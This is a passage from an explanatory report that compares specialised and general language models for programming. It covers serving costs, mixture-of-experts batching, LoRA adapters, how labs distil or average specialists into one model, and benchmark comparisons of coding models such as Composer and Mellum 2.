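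Once a batch needs nearly every expert, further requests require almost no extra reading of expert weights. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 requests needed 62% of all experts and batches of 64 needed 95%. Newer models benefit more from large batches. According to *Sieve* (2026), many of their experts still spend more time on reading than on arithmetic once a batch has 64 requests, while hardly any do in the older Mixtral model.

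Suppose a provider replaces Qwen3-30B-A3B with a coding half and a chat half, each with 64 experts per layer, and 16 requests divide evenly between them. By the formula above, each half reads 42 experts for its 8 requests, for a total of 84, compared with 82 for the original model. The arithmetic per token stays the same.

Splitting a model into a coding half and a chat half doesn't save memory if the provider hosts both. At 8 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes up about 36 gigabytes and a version with half its experts takes up about 19, so the two halves take up about 38. The total is higher because each half needs its own copy of the attention layers and the other parts that process every token. The two halves would probably also have fewer different experts than the original, since some experts would be in both.

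A company that serves only programmers gains by keeping just the coding half, if it can accept some loss of quality. The 17 gigabytes of memory this frees can hold the stored context of more requests, which allows bigger batches.

### Pooling demand

One shared model also needs less spare capacity. Suppose ten programming languages each have 100 requests in progress on average, and these numbers vary randomly and independently. For random arrivals, the standard deviation, or typical size of the fluctuations, is the square root of the average, which is 10 requests per language. To cover a rise of three standard deviations, a provider needs capacity for 130 requests in each language, or 1,300 in total. If one model serves all ten languages, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 32, so capacity for 1,095 requests is enough. This is 16% less, because a peak in one language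 often coincides with a lull in another.

Sharing one model saves less capacity if demand for different languages rises and falls together, as it does when programmers in one time zone start work in the morning. If demand for every pair of languages has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of total demand is 10 × √(10 × (1 + 9ρ)). At a correlation of 0.5, the shared model needs capacity for about 1,222 requests. At a correlation of 1, it needs capacity for 1,300, the same as separate models. Combining users on different continents saves more capacity because they are busy at different hours.

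Rare languages gain the most from sharing a model. By the same rule, a provider serving a hundred languages that average one request each would need capacity for 400 requests if each language had its own model, but only 130 if they all shared one.

Rarely used models can waste processor capacity. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 779 models on Alibaba's cloud service, the least popular 94.1% received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 processors. These processors handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second each, while a processor with one busy model can typically handle several. Even light traffic keeps many models busy, because each request takes a while to finish. In one example, 100 models received a total of 3.7 requests per second and each request took about 17 seconds, so an average of 47 models had at least one request in progress.

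Providers can't just start a model whenever someone requests it. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) explains that large models take too long to load and prepare to handle sudden bursts of requests. Forecasting demand helps to some extent. *SageServe* (2025) forecast demand for four models in three regions and cut processor hours by 25% on a week of real traffic with over 10 million requests.

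Xiang and colleagues developed a stronger remedy, a system that can pause one model mid-answer and run another, so up to seven models can share a processor. On Alibaba's service, it cut the number of processors needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213. Much of the waste is therefore avoidable, although requests for different models still can't share a batch.

### Maintaining many models

Some of the work of building a specialist model is the same however many people use it. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues for small specialists, but the process it describes for making them has many steps. A developer records the requests that a general model receives, removes personal data and sorts the requests into tasks. The developer then chooses candidate models, finetunes them on 10,000 to 100,000 examples and repeats the process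 as usage changes. The paper says that finetuning takes only a few processor hours, so most of the effort is presumably in the data and the testing.

Every version of a model needs its own quality and safety tests, because further training can change behaviour unrelated to the new subject. A provider that updates ten specialised models four times a year would have to test forty versions, compared with four for a single general model.

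A newer general model can also reduce or erase a specialist's lead, as Qwen3 reduced the lead of the Polish model Bielik. The specialist's developers then have to repeat their work on the new model or keep offering an older one.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Eric Drexler argues that such costs explain why specialists have been slow to spread, even though they require less computation. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, training computation grows with the square of the size. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could then train 100 models with 50 billion, or 10,000 with 5 billion. The last figure overstates the advantage of specialists, because developers now train small models on far more text than that rule assumes.

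Drexler sees expertise as the first obstacle to specialised models. Someone has to decide where specialisation is worthwhile, choose the data and judge the answers. The people who can do this for medicine work in hospitals and universities, and few of them know how to train models. AI developers do, but they can most easily judge software, so it is easiest for them to train one model on everything. The second obstacle is coordination, which includes choosing the right specialist model and passing on the information it needs.

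Drexler expects both obstacles to shrink as AI systems help experts build specialist models and learn to direct other models. That seems plausible, but his evidence for rapid adoption is weak because it comes largely from an AI-written summary that he reproduces in a footnote and says he did not check. The first obstacle, a lack of expertise, applies less to programming because AI developers are themselves the experts, so it can't explain why they haven't built more models specialised for Python.

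### Requests that mix languages

A single programming request often involves several languages. If a programmer asks in English for a faster monthly sales report, the model may have to read Python code, rewrite an SQL query, change a configuration file, run tests with shell commands and correct the documentation. A Python specialist would have to be good at all of these, which would make it much less specialised, or pass parts of the job to other models.

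Passing work to specialist models requires a router, a program that chooses a model for each request or step. This is separate from the routers inside a mixture-of-experts model. If the router chooses the wrong specialist, the whole answer may fail. For example, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is good at Python but would almost always fail to solve a Rust problem.

Routing mistakes add up over a long job. If a router has a 95% chance of making a suitable choice at each step, independently of the other steps, only 36% of 20-step jobs will have no routing mistakes.

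Switching to a specialist partway through a job takes time, even when it is the right model to use. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, points out that differently finetuned versions of a model generally can't reuse each other's stored context. A specialist that joins a job after 50,000 tokens of code and conversation therefore has to process all of them before it can write anything, while a general model that has been handling the job can continue from the context it has already stored.

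Dividing work among models can also bring little benefit. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) tested open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters in three setups: a single model alone, a single model with tools such as search, and a team of models. The single model with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added overhead with limited gains.

### The case for small specialists

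Belcak and colleagues focus on agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a job. Many of these calls are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in the fields of a command in a fixed format. They argue that a finetuned model with under 10 billion parameters can do this reliably, and that an agent's own records provide the training data. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They also examined three open agent programs and, according to *Exstill* (2026), estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls made to large ones.

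The cost comparison favours small models less when the large model is a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so a specialist with 7 billion active parameters would do more than twice as much arithmetic, though the specialist would still need much less memory.

There is good evidence that small models can do well on narrow tasks. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports that a finetuned model with only 350 million parameters passed 77.55% of tests of its ability to use software tools. The comparison models, which had 20 to 500 times as many parameters, all scored at least 47 percentage points lower. A specialist can also assist a general model. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), the total cost per problem was 3 or 4 cents when an 8-billion-parameter model trained to criticise the work of larger coding agents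 was the critic, compared with 17 to 27 cents when Claude Opus 4.6 was.

Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, argues that tasks which look narrow often depend on general knowledge. He says that broad experience makes people better at sorting emails or investigating security alerts, and he expects the same of models. He also expects general models to become cheap enough to make custom ones unnecessary. An experiment in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) supports the first point. Replacing an agent's small model with a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points and its cost by about 3 cents per task. However, the experiment had only 40 tasks and didn't test a small model trained for them.

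Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised model is harder to keep in constant use than a general one, and that the savings from serving everyone with one large model might outweigh the benefit of using smaller ones. They expect better scheduling software to help, but regard the question as open. In a later article, NVIDIA describes systems in which small models do most of an agent's routine work and large models handle tasks that need general ability. NVIDIA sells products for building such systems, so it has an interest in their success.

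Small specialist models are therefore best suited to simple, stable tasks with enough traffic to fill large batches. Pretraining a small model pays off only after about a trillion tokens of traffic, by DatologyAI's estimate, while finetuning an existing one pays off much sooner. Requests to edit a software project are far less uniform than calls to a fixed set of tools.

### One base model with many adapters

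Adapters let specialists share most of their parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the general model unchanged. The most common kind is called LoRA. Where the general model multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers W, a model with a LoRA adapter calculates

y = Wx + BAx

A and B are thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, the median in Kliukovkin's survey of 7,051 public adapters, adds only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of W's total.

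*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that an adapter is usually about 1% of the size of the model. Ten complete specialised models based on a 36-gigabyte model would take up 360 gigabytes, while one copy of that model with ten adapters would take up just under 40. Providers can also batch requests for different adapters together when applying the base model's weights (Wx), which is most of the computation.

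A provider can also add BA to W permanently. Generating a token then takes no more computation than with W alone, but the specialist needs its own copy of W, and its requests can no longer be batched with those for other models.

*ExpertWeave* (Shi, Sadri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much memory specialists save by sharing a base model. It used a different kind of adapter, which replaces some of the experts in a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Two complete specialists filled 58.6 of the 64 gigabytes on one processor, leaving room for only about 6,000 tokens of stored context, and three didn't fit. Two specialists that shared a base model left room for 572,000 tokens and were as accurate as separate copies. Specialisation can also help a lot on a narrow task, since an adapter raised accuracy at recognising what a user wants from 18.6% to 78.8%.

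Serving 20 adapters increased response times by 4% to 11% compared with the base model alone. Sharing one model also handled uneven demand better. When at least 80% of requests were for one of two specialists, the shared model generated 14% to 18% more tokens per second on two processors than two separate copies did on four, because one copy was overloaded while the other was mostly idle.

The extra work grows when a batch contains many different adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the batch at 256 requests and varied the number of LoRA adapters.

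| Base model | Time per step with 8 adapters | Time per step with 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 ms | 80.0 ms |

Part of this slowdown came from software that reserved processor time for a full batch for every adapter. Fixing this cut the time spent on 128 adapters by about 28%. Li and colleagues also found that a model sometimes needs its adapter only at the start. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.63 percentage points of accuracy when it used the adapter only to process the question and for one step of the answer. The losses were larger on school mathematics and science questions.

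It's hard to say how much adapters cost in ordinary use. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving several versions of one model and found no public record of language-model traffic that shows which adapters people request. Demand seems very uneven, since 1% of public adapters account for 30% of downloads.

### Private machines

A programmer who runs a model at home usually processes one request at a time. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives the example of a 256-megabyte table in a model's final layer. A phone or laptop reads the whole table to generate one token for one person, while a data centre that batches 256 requests generates 256 tokens from the same read.

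A provider also spreads the memory that holds the model over many requests. With 300 requests in progress, a 36-gigabyte model takes up 0.12 gigabytes per request. The programmer has to buy all 36 gigabytes, which sit idle most of the day. Removing half of the experts would save the provider about 0.06 gigabytes per request, but it could decide whether the programmer can run the model at all. An adapter doesn't reduce the memory the programmer needs, because the whole base model still has to fit.

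Some organisations have to run their own models. In a letter that NVIDIA published alongside the paper by Belcak and colleagues, Alexei Novikov writes that many banks and other companies can't send personal data or business secrets to an outside service. Small models let them use agents on their own machines.

Such a machine can still serve many people at once. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested the general model Qwen3-8B with three adapters on graphics cards that a small company could afford. On one RTX 5090, output rose from 889 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests to 1,683 with 64, and switching between adapters caused little delay. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to share on local machines, because a batch of requests uses many more experts than a single request does. *ELMoE-3D* (2026) describes the resulting memory demand as a severe bottleneck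 for organisations that run these models on-premises.

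## Why do laboratories train specialists and then combine them into one model?

Companies that offer one general model to the public often train specialists first. They make several copies of a pretrained model, train each copy in one field, such as mathematics or programming, and then produce a single model that can do what all the copies can. They rarely release the copies. Each copy has the same size and pretraining as the combined model, so comparing the two in the copy's own field shows fairly directly how much performance a model loses by being general. The few developers who publish this comparison mostly report small losses, and on some programming tests the combined model does better than the specialist.

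### Training the specialists

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a typical account. The company trains specialists in six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. It also uses the method for writing and question answering. Each specialist starts from the same pretrained model and learns by reinforcement learning on problems from its field, with a program checking its answers or running its code. A program cannot check an essay, so for such tasks *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using a model to grade the answers against written criteria.

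Training one model on all these fields together would be simpler, but improving one skill can make others worse. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes this as a see-saw effect. Training on the fields one after another has a similar drawback. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reports that each new stage of reinforcement learning can weaken skills from earlier stages.

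Separate training also suits the way large companies work. *Command A* (2025) explains that each team at the Canadian company Cohere could choose its own data and settings and work at its own pace. Code and mathematics have many examples that a program can check, while safety training relies more on human annotators. Cohere used 500 separate measures to guide the final model, and thinks this would have been much less practical in a more centralised organisation.

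However, interference isn't inevitable. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on mathematics, science, code and tool use together and saw steady gains in all four. Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning in about 120,000 programming environments also improved mathematics and general reasoning. Problem-solving skills may conflict less with one another than with holding a pleasant conversation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two specialists, one for reasoning and agent work and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

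### Copying the specialists' written answers

The simplest way to combine specialists is to have them write answers and finetune one model, called the student, on the results.

DeepSeek-V3.2, *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) all used this method. *GLM-4.5* combined specialists in reasoning, agent work and general conversation. One advantage is that developers can discard the specialists' bad answers before training the combined model. For GLM-4.5, they removed repetitive or truncated answers, checked answers to questions with a definite solution, and kept records of tool use only if the tools had been called properly and the task had reached its expected end. Dropping the half of the prompts that produced the shortest answers raised scores in mathematics and science by 2% to 4%, even though it halved the training data. Using four answers to each of the remaining, harder prompts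 added another 1% to 2%.

The student trains only on text that specialists wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If it departs at random from what the specialist would write at 1% of tokens, it has less than a 1% chance of writing 500 tokens without a departure. After the first departure, it may be in a situation that no training answer covered. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model that combines twelve specialists, calls this problem exposure bias and argues that it most affects models meant to work in every field.

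### Correcting the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias by letting the student write the answers. The developers give it a problem, choose the specialist for that kind of problem and run the student's answer through the specialist. The specialist writes nothing. At every position in the student's answer, it calculates how probable each possible next token is. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's by reducing a measure called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

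D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is 0 if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose the student is writing a Python loop and has to choose between "<" and "<=". The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the coding specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then D is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. Training reduces D by shifting the student's probability from "<" to "<=".

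The student gets this correction where it was likely to go wrong. If it has already written a faulty line, the specialist's probabilities also show how to continue from there, which a specialist's own error-free solution wouldn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a whole program only one score, so developers have to compare many attempts at the same problem to find out which choices helped. Zhipu AI used 32 attempts per problem in GLM-5's reasoning training but only one in distillation. Unusually, its teachers were earlier versions of GLM-5, saved at the end of each training stage, rather than specialists trained side by side. The student learns from them to recover skills it has lost since.

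The formula weights each token by the student's probability. This penalises the student heavily for favouring tokens with a low probability under the specialist, but only lightly for ignoring some of the specialist's alternatives. A student can therefore learn one reliable way to solve a problem without learning all of them. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which combines four specialists, weights by the specialist's probabilities instead, using its 32 most likely tokens and grouping the rest together.

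Calculating D over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory. Solar Open 2's vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, so the specialist's probabilities for one small batch would fill about 26 gigabytes. Its developers therefore transfer the specialist's final hidden states, which are 48 times smaller, and recalculate the probabilities from them in pieces. The twelve specialists, with 250 billion parameters each, also don't fit on the processors together, so the system loads one at a time.

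A version that needs less computation looks only at the token the student wrote and uses log(q/p) as its reward. In the loop example, the reward is −1.79 if the student wrote "<" and +0.81 if it wrote "<=". Over many attempts these rewards average −0.75, which is −D, but single rewards vary widely around that average. Xiaomi and Zhipu AI use this version, as does *Motif 3* (2026), which combines seven specialists. DeepSeek, which combined more than ten for DeepSeek-V4, reports that this variation often makes training unstable, so it calculates the full sum instead.

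Either version needs a specialist whose probabilities are still meaningful on text the student wrote. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) notes that the corrections become less reliable as the two models drift apart. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes checking for this by measuring how much the student's most likely next tokens overlap with the specialist's. The risk of drift is a good reason to start all the models from one base model.

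### Averaging the parameters

Cohere used a third method for Command A, a general model with 111 billion parameters. Its teams trained specialists in areas such as code, mathematics and reasoning, tool use, multilingual work and safety, all starting from one model that could already follow instructions. They then averaged the specialists' parameters:

θ = Σ w_i θ_i

θ_i is the full list of specialist i's parameters, and the weights w_i add up to 1. With two specialists of equal weight, the result keeps half of the change that each one's training made. Giving the code specialist more weight usually improves code, but it takes weight away from the others, and Cohere found the damage to them much harder to predict. The company searched for good weights by trial and error. Each average took little computation to make, though testing it took far more.

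When Cohere combined specialists to make Command A, it found that the best reasoning specialist sometimes made the combined model worse, and that even small differences in formatting between specialists could cause problems. It concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was. To keep them compatible, Cohere mixed some data from other fields into each specialist's training, so none was trained only on its own field.

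*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces averaging with a least-squares problem that has an exact solution. For each layer, it finds the parameters that best reproduce every specialist's outputs on that specialist's own answers. A few hundred answers are enough. The combined model came close to each specialist and was more accurate on average than any of them. The choice of answers mattered for hard problems. A few answers that repeated themselves in a loop made up a large share of the tokens, and removing them let the combined model match its mathematics specialist.

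Developers can also combine parameter merging with on-policy distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does this with specialists in areas such as science, questions about images and the use of graphical interfaces. Each specialist is the best in its own field but trails the others elsewhere. The researchers first merge the specialists' parameters to give the student a strong starting point, then use the same specialists as its teachers in distillation. Both steps are possible because all the specialists come from one base model.

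### What does the combined model lose?

Xiaomi has published the clearest comparison. It trained specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, then combined them into MiMo-V2-Flash by on-policy distillation. The table shows the seven tests on which the best teacher was a separately trained model.

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after | Difference from specialist |
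|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (issues in software projects) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
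| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

In programming, the student did almost as well as the specialist. The 0.8-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is four of the benchmark's 500 problems, which could easily be chance. The student also beat its specialists on five of the seven tests, although mostly by tiny margins. This may be partly because Xiaomi normally adds a reward for correct answers to the distillation reward, so the student doesn't learn only from the specialists.

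BrowseComp is the clear exception. The student closed less than a third of the gap to the specialist there, which contradicts Xiaomi's statement that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. The BrowseComp specialist was also the only one in the table that came from finetuning instead of reinforcement learning. In creative writing, where the student had no better teacher than itself, its score also fell during the combination, from 90.1 to 86.2.

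Cohere reports that averaging lowered scores by 1.8% on average compared with the specialists, and that code was the field it preserved least well. It also published the code specialist's scores next to those of the finished Command A:

| Test | Code specialist | Command A |
|---|---|---|
| Python exercises (MBPP+) | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| HumanEval in six languages | 77.5 | 76.2 |
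| Writing COBOL | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Translating COBOL to Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 85.4 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 8.9 | 14.7 |

The specialist was clearly better at COBOL, which has little public code, and on this set of database queries. The two were about equal in Python. The general model was better at changing existing code, although Cohere hadn't trained either model for that. This work requires understanding a problem description and making precise changes, so broader training may well help.

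Command A had extra training after the averaging to bring its answers closer to what people prefer, so the comparison isn't purely one of narrow against general. Averaging had kept most of the specialists' benchmark scores, but when human judges compared answers to coding requests, the averaged model won only 30.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the extra training, it won 46.8% of the time.

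Other developers report fewer details. DeepSeek says that finetuning on the specialists' answers brought DeepSeek-V3.2's student model to only marginally below the specialists' performance, and that later reinforcement learning closed the gap, but it gives no figures with this statement. The accounts of how specialists were combined into GLM-4.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2 also leave out the specialists' scores. It is therefore hard to check DeepSeek's claim that its newer method practically avoids the performance losses from averaging and mixed training.

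### Why the specialists stay unreleased

Xiaomi's coding specialist scores only 0.8 points higher than the combined model on SWE-bench Verified, so a programmer would gain very little from it and would lose the other specialists' skills. Both models have 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, so the specialist needs just as much memory and computation. Running a second model would also split Xiaomi's users' requests into smaller batches.

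None of the specialists described in these reports serves a single programming language, so they aren't narrow enough for the programmer who wanted a Python model either. Cohere's code specialist trained mainly on eight languages, including Python, Rust and COBOL, and five dialects of the database language SQL. All the specialists also started from a model with general pretraining. The small gaps in the tables therefore show that one model can hold several sets of skills with little loss of quality, but not how small a Python model could be.

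DeepSeek first offered specialist models as products and later used them to train general models. It merged its separate chat and coding models into DeepSeek-V2.5 in September 2024. That December, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described distilling the skills of an R1-series reasoning model into a general model. A year later, DeepSeek trained coding specialists again for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only to produce training data.

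DeepSeek did release one narrower model at that point, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, with a smaller penalty for long answers, and it reached gold-medal level at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Some of that success came from longer reasoning, which also requires more computation for each answer.

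## Which narrow coding models are in use, and how do they compare with general ones?

Several companies that sell programming tools use specialised coding models in their products. The strongest of these models are large general models trained further on code. They come close to the leading general models on programming tests, at a much lower price. JetBrains, which makes code editors, also supplies tiny models that each complete code in a single language, and millions of programmers use the feature. JetBrains has also made two versions of one medium-sized model, one tuned for Python alone and the other for many languages. The Python version was at best slightly better at Python than the multi-language version, and it did worse on JetBrains' own test.

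### A trillion-parameter coding model

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent and trains a model called Composer for it. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a general mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that closely imitated its own product. Although Composer is specialised for programming, it is too large to run on a laptop, since it takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter.

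Composer 2 uses the same memory and computation per token as Kimi K2.5, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the extra training achieved. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in Cursor's comparison, with the developers' own figures in brackets where they exist.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
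| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 58.0 (65.4) | 66.5 (75.1) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (issues in software projects) | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 75.8 (77.8) | 76.8 |

The extra training added 25 points on CursorBench and 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it added almost 9 points by Cursor's measurement, but less than 1 if Moonshot's own score for Kimi is the fair baseline. A model's score depends partly on the software that lets it read files and run commands, and Cursor trained Composer with its own software.

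CursorBench favours Composer for the same reason. Cursor also chose Kimi as its base model partly because of how well it predicted Cursor's own code. But the test covers a kind of work that public benchmarks mostly miss. Its median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are at most a third as long. A company that trains a model for this work should expect its largest gain there. All three tests concern software, so they don't measure what Composer lost in other subjects.

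In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the pretraining also performed better after the reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Coder was already a coding model, so even a specialised model could benefit from more pretraining on code.

### Is Composer cheap because it is specialised?

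Cursor says that Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5. The next table shows some of Cursor's published results on CursorBench 3.1, comparing Composer 2.5 with models from mid-2026. The words after the general models' names are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 Max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
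| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Fable 5 Low | 64.2% | $5.70 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 62.6% | $3.59 |

Composer 2.5 scored about one point below GPT-5.5 at its highest listed setting and cost an eighth as much. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored almost ten points higher than Composer but cost 33 times as much. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

These costs are prices, which include any profit each company adds, because Cursor doesn't know how much computation its competitors' models use. Composer's low price can't come mainly from its narrow purpose. Specialisation improved the quality of Kimi K2.5, a general model that was already cheap to serve, but removed none of its parameters, so the two models should cost the same per token to run. Cursor also avoided the cost of the first pretraining, because Moonshot had released Kimi's parameters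 for anyone to download.

Composer 2.5 also did well in testing independent of Cursor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task. The article adds that Cursor hasn't disclosed the data for the additional training, so some of the gain may come from data that other developers don't have but that a general model could also have used.

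Composer's future is unclear. In November 2026, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, included Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, but not Composer. There was no explanation for the omission.

### Small coding models against small general ones

For someone whose computer has limited memory, a comparison between small models is more useful. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that JetBrains trained from scratch for software engineering, with 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active. The report compares it with general models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and with Seed-Coder-8B, a more narrowly specialised coding model from ByteDance. The scores in the table are percentages, and none of the models reasoned at length before answering.

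| Test | Mellum 2 (12B) | Seed-Coder (8B) | Qwen3.5 (4B) | Qwen3.5 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs (EvalPlus) | 78.4 | 73.8 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Programs in seven other languages (MultiPL-E) | 67.1 | 77.0 | 51.0 | 67.1 |
| Contest problems (LiveCodeBench) | 37.2 | 28.1 | 51.0 | 63.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 78.1 | 38.1 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 40.9 | 20.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
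| Noticing false premises (BS-Bench) | 18.0 | 5.0 | 56.9 | 61.0 |

Seed-Coder and the larger Qwen model are the closest in size. Although Seed-Coder came out in 2025, before Qwen3.5, it was slightly better at short Python programs and ten points better across the seven other languages. Seed-Coder was far worse at contest problems, where the main difficulty is finding an algorithm, and its score on science questions was below the 25% expected from guessing.

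Mellum 2 shows a milder version of the same pattern. It does less than a third as much arithmetic per token as the larger Qwen model but needs a third more memory, so which is cheaper to run depends on the machine. Mellum 2's low score for noticing false premises could matter in programming too, for example when someone asks for a fix to a function that isn't causing the problem. Kojic and colleagues suspect that the model's later training encouraged compliance.

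When the models reasoned before answering, Mellum 2 caught up with the larger Qwen model on contest problems, scoring 69.9% against 68.3%. Before reinforcement learning, Mellum 2 had scored 75.1%, the figure Kojic and colleagues emphasise in their discussion. Every model in these tests picked the most probable token at each step, which may suit some models better than others.

JetBrains trained even this model mostly on material other than code. Code made up about a third of the 10.65 trillion pretraining tokens, rising from 23% in the first stage to 59% in the last. More than half of the total was web pages and other general text, and a tenth was mathematics. Raw program files supplied about 958 billion tokens over three passes, so JetBrains had only about 320 billion unique tokens of them across all programming languages. The rest of the code portion came from web pages and from generated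 or rewritten material such as summaries, tests and translations. Someone training only on Python would have much less to start from. Kojic and colleagues found that repeating a dataset more than four times brought no further gain, which agrees with the earlier research on repeated text.

### A contest specialist overtaken by a general model

In 2024, OpenAI tuned a version of its reasoning model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics. The model, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask of a problem, and OpenAI used a complex, hand-designed strategy to choose which ones to submit.

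*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model. o3 wrote only 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI used a simpler method to choose among them. It scored higher than o1-ioi and passed the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions. In its reasoning, o3 had begun to use part of the strategy that people had designed for o1-ioi. OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning is enough for such results without field-specific methods.

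But o3 was a newer model trained with much more computation than o1, and the study didn't compare it with a contest-tuned version of o3. The olympiad problems were also public by the time of the test. The result shows that a specialist can quickly become obsolete when general models are improving fast, but not that it loses to a general model trained with the same computation.

Cursor's comparison shows a similar reversal. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, scored 59.1% on CursorBench, while the newer general model GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%. Cursor also measured GPT-5.4 about two points ahead on each of the two public tests. On Terminal-Bench, however, OpenAI reported a higher score for GPT-5.3 Codex, at 77.3% against 75.1%.

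A general model can do well in a programming contest with a procedure designed for that contest. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write many programs for the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). They grouped the programs by behaviour, ranked them, and took turns submitting from different groups so as not to waste the limited submissions. This method reached gold-medal level. They specialised the procedure rather than the model, so anyone can still use the same model for other work.

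### One completion model, tuned for Python or for everything

Code completion is a much narrower task than solving problems. As a programmer types, the model takes the code before and after the cursor and suggests what should go between them. It has to respond within about half a second and doesn't need to hold a conversation.

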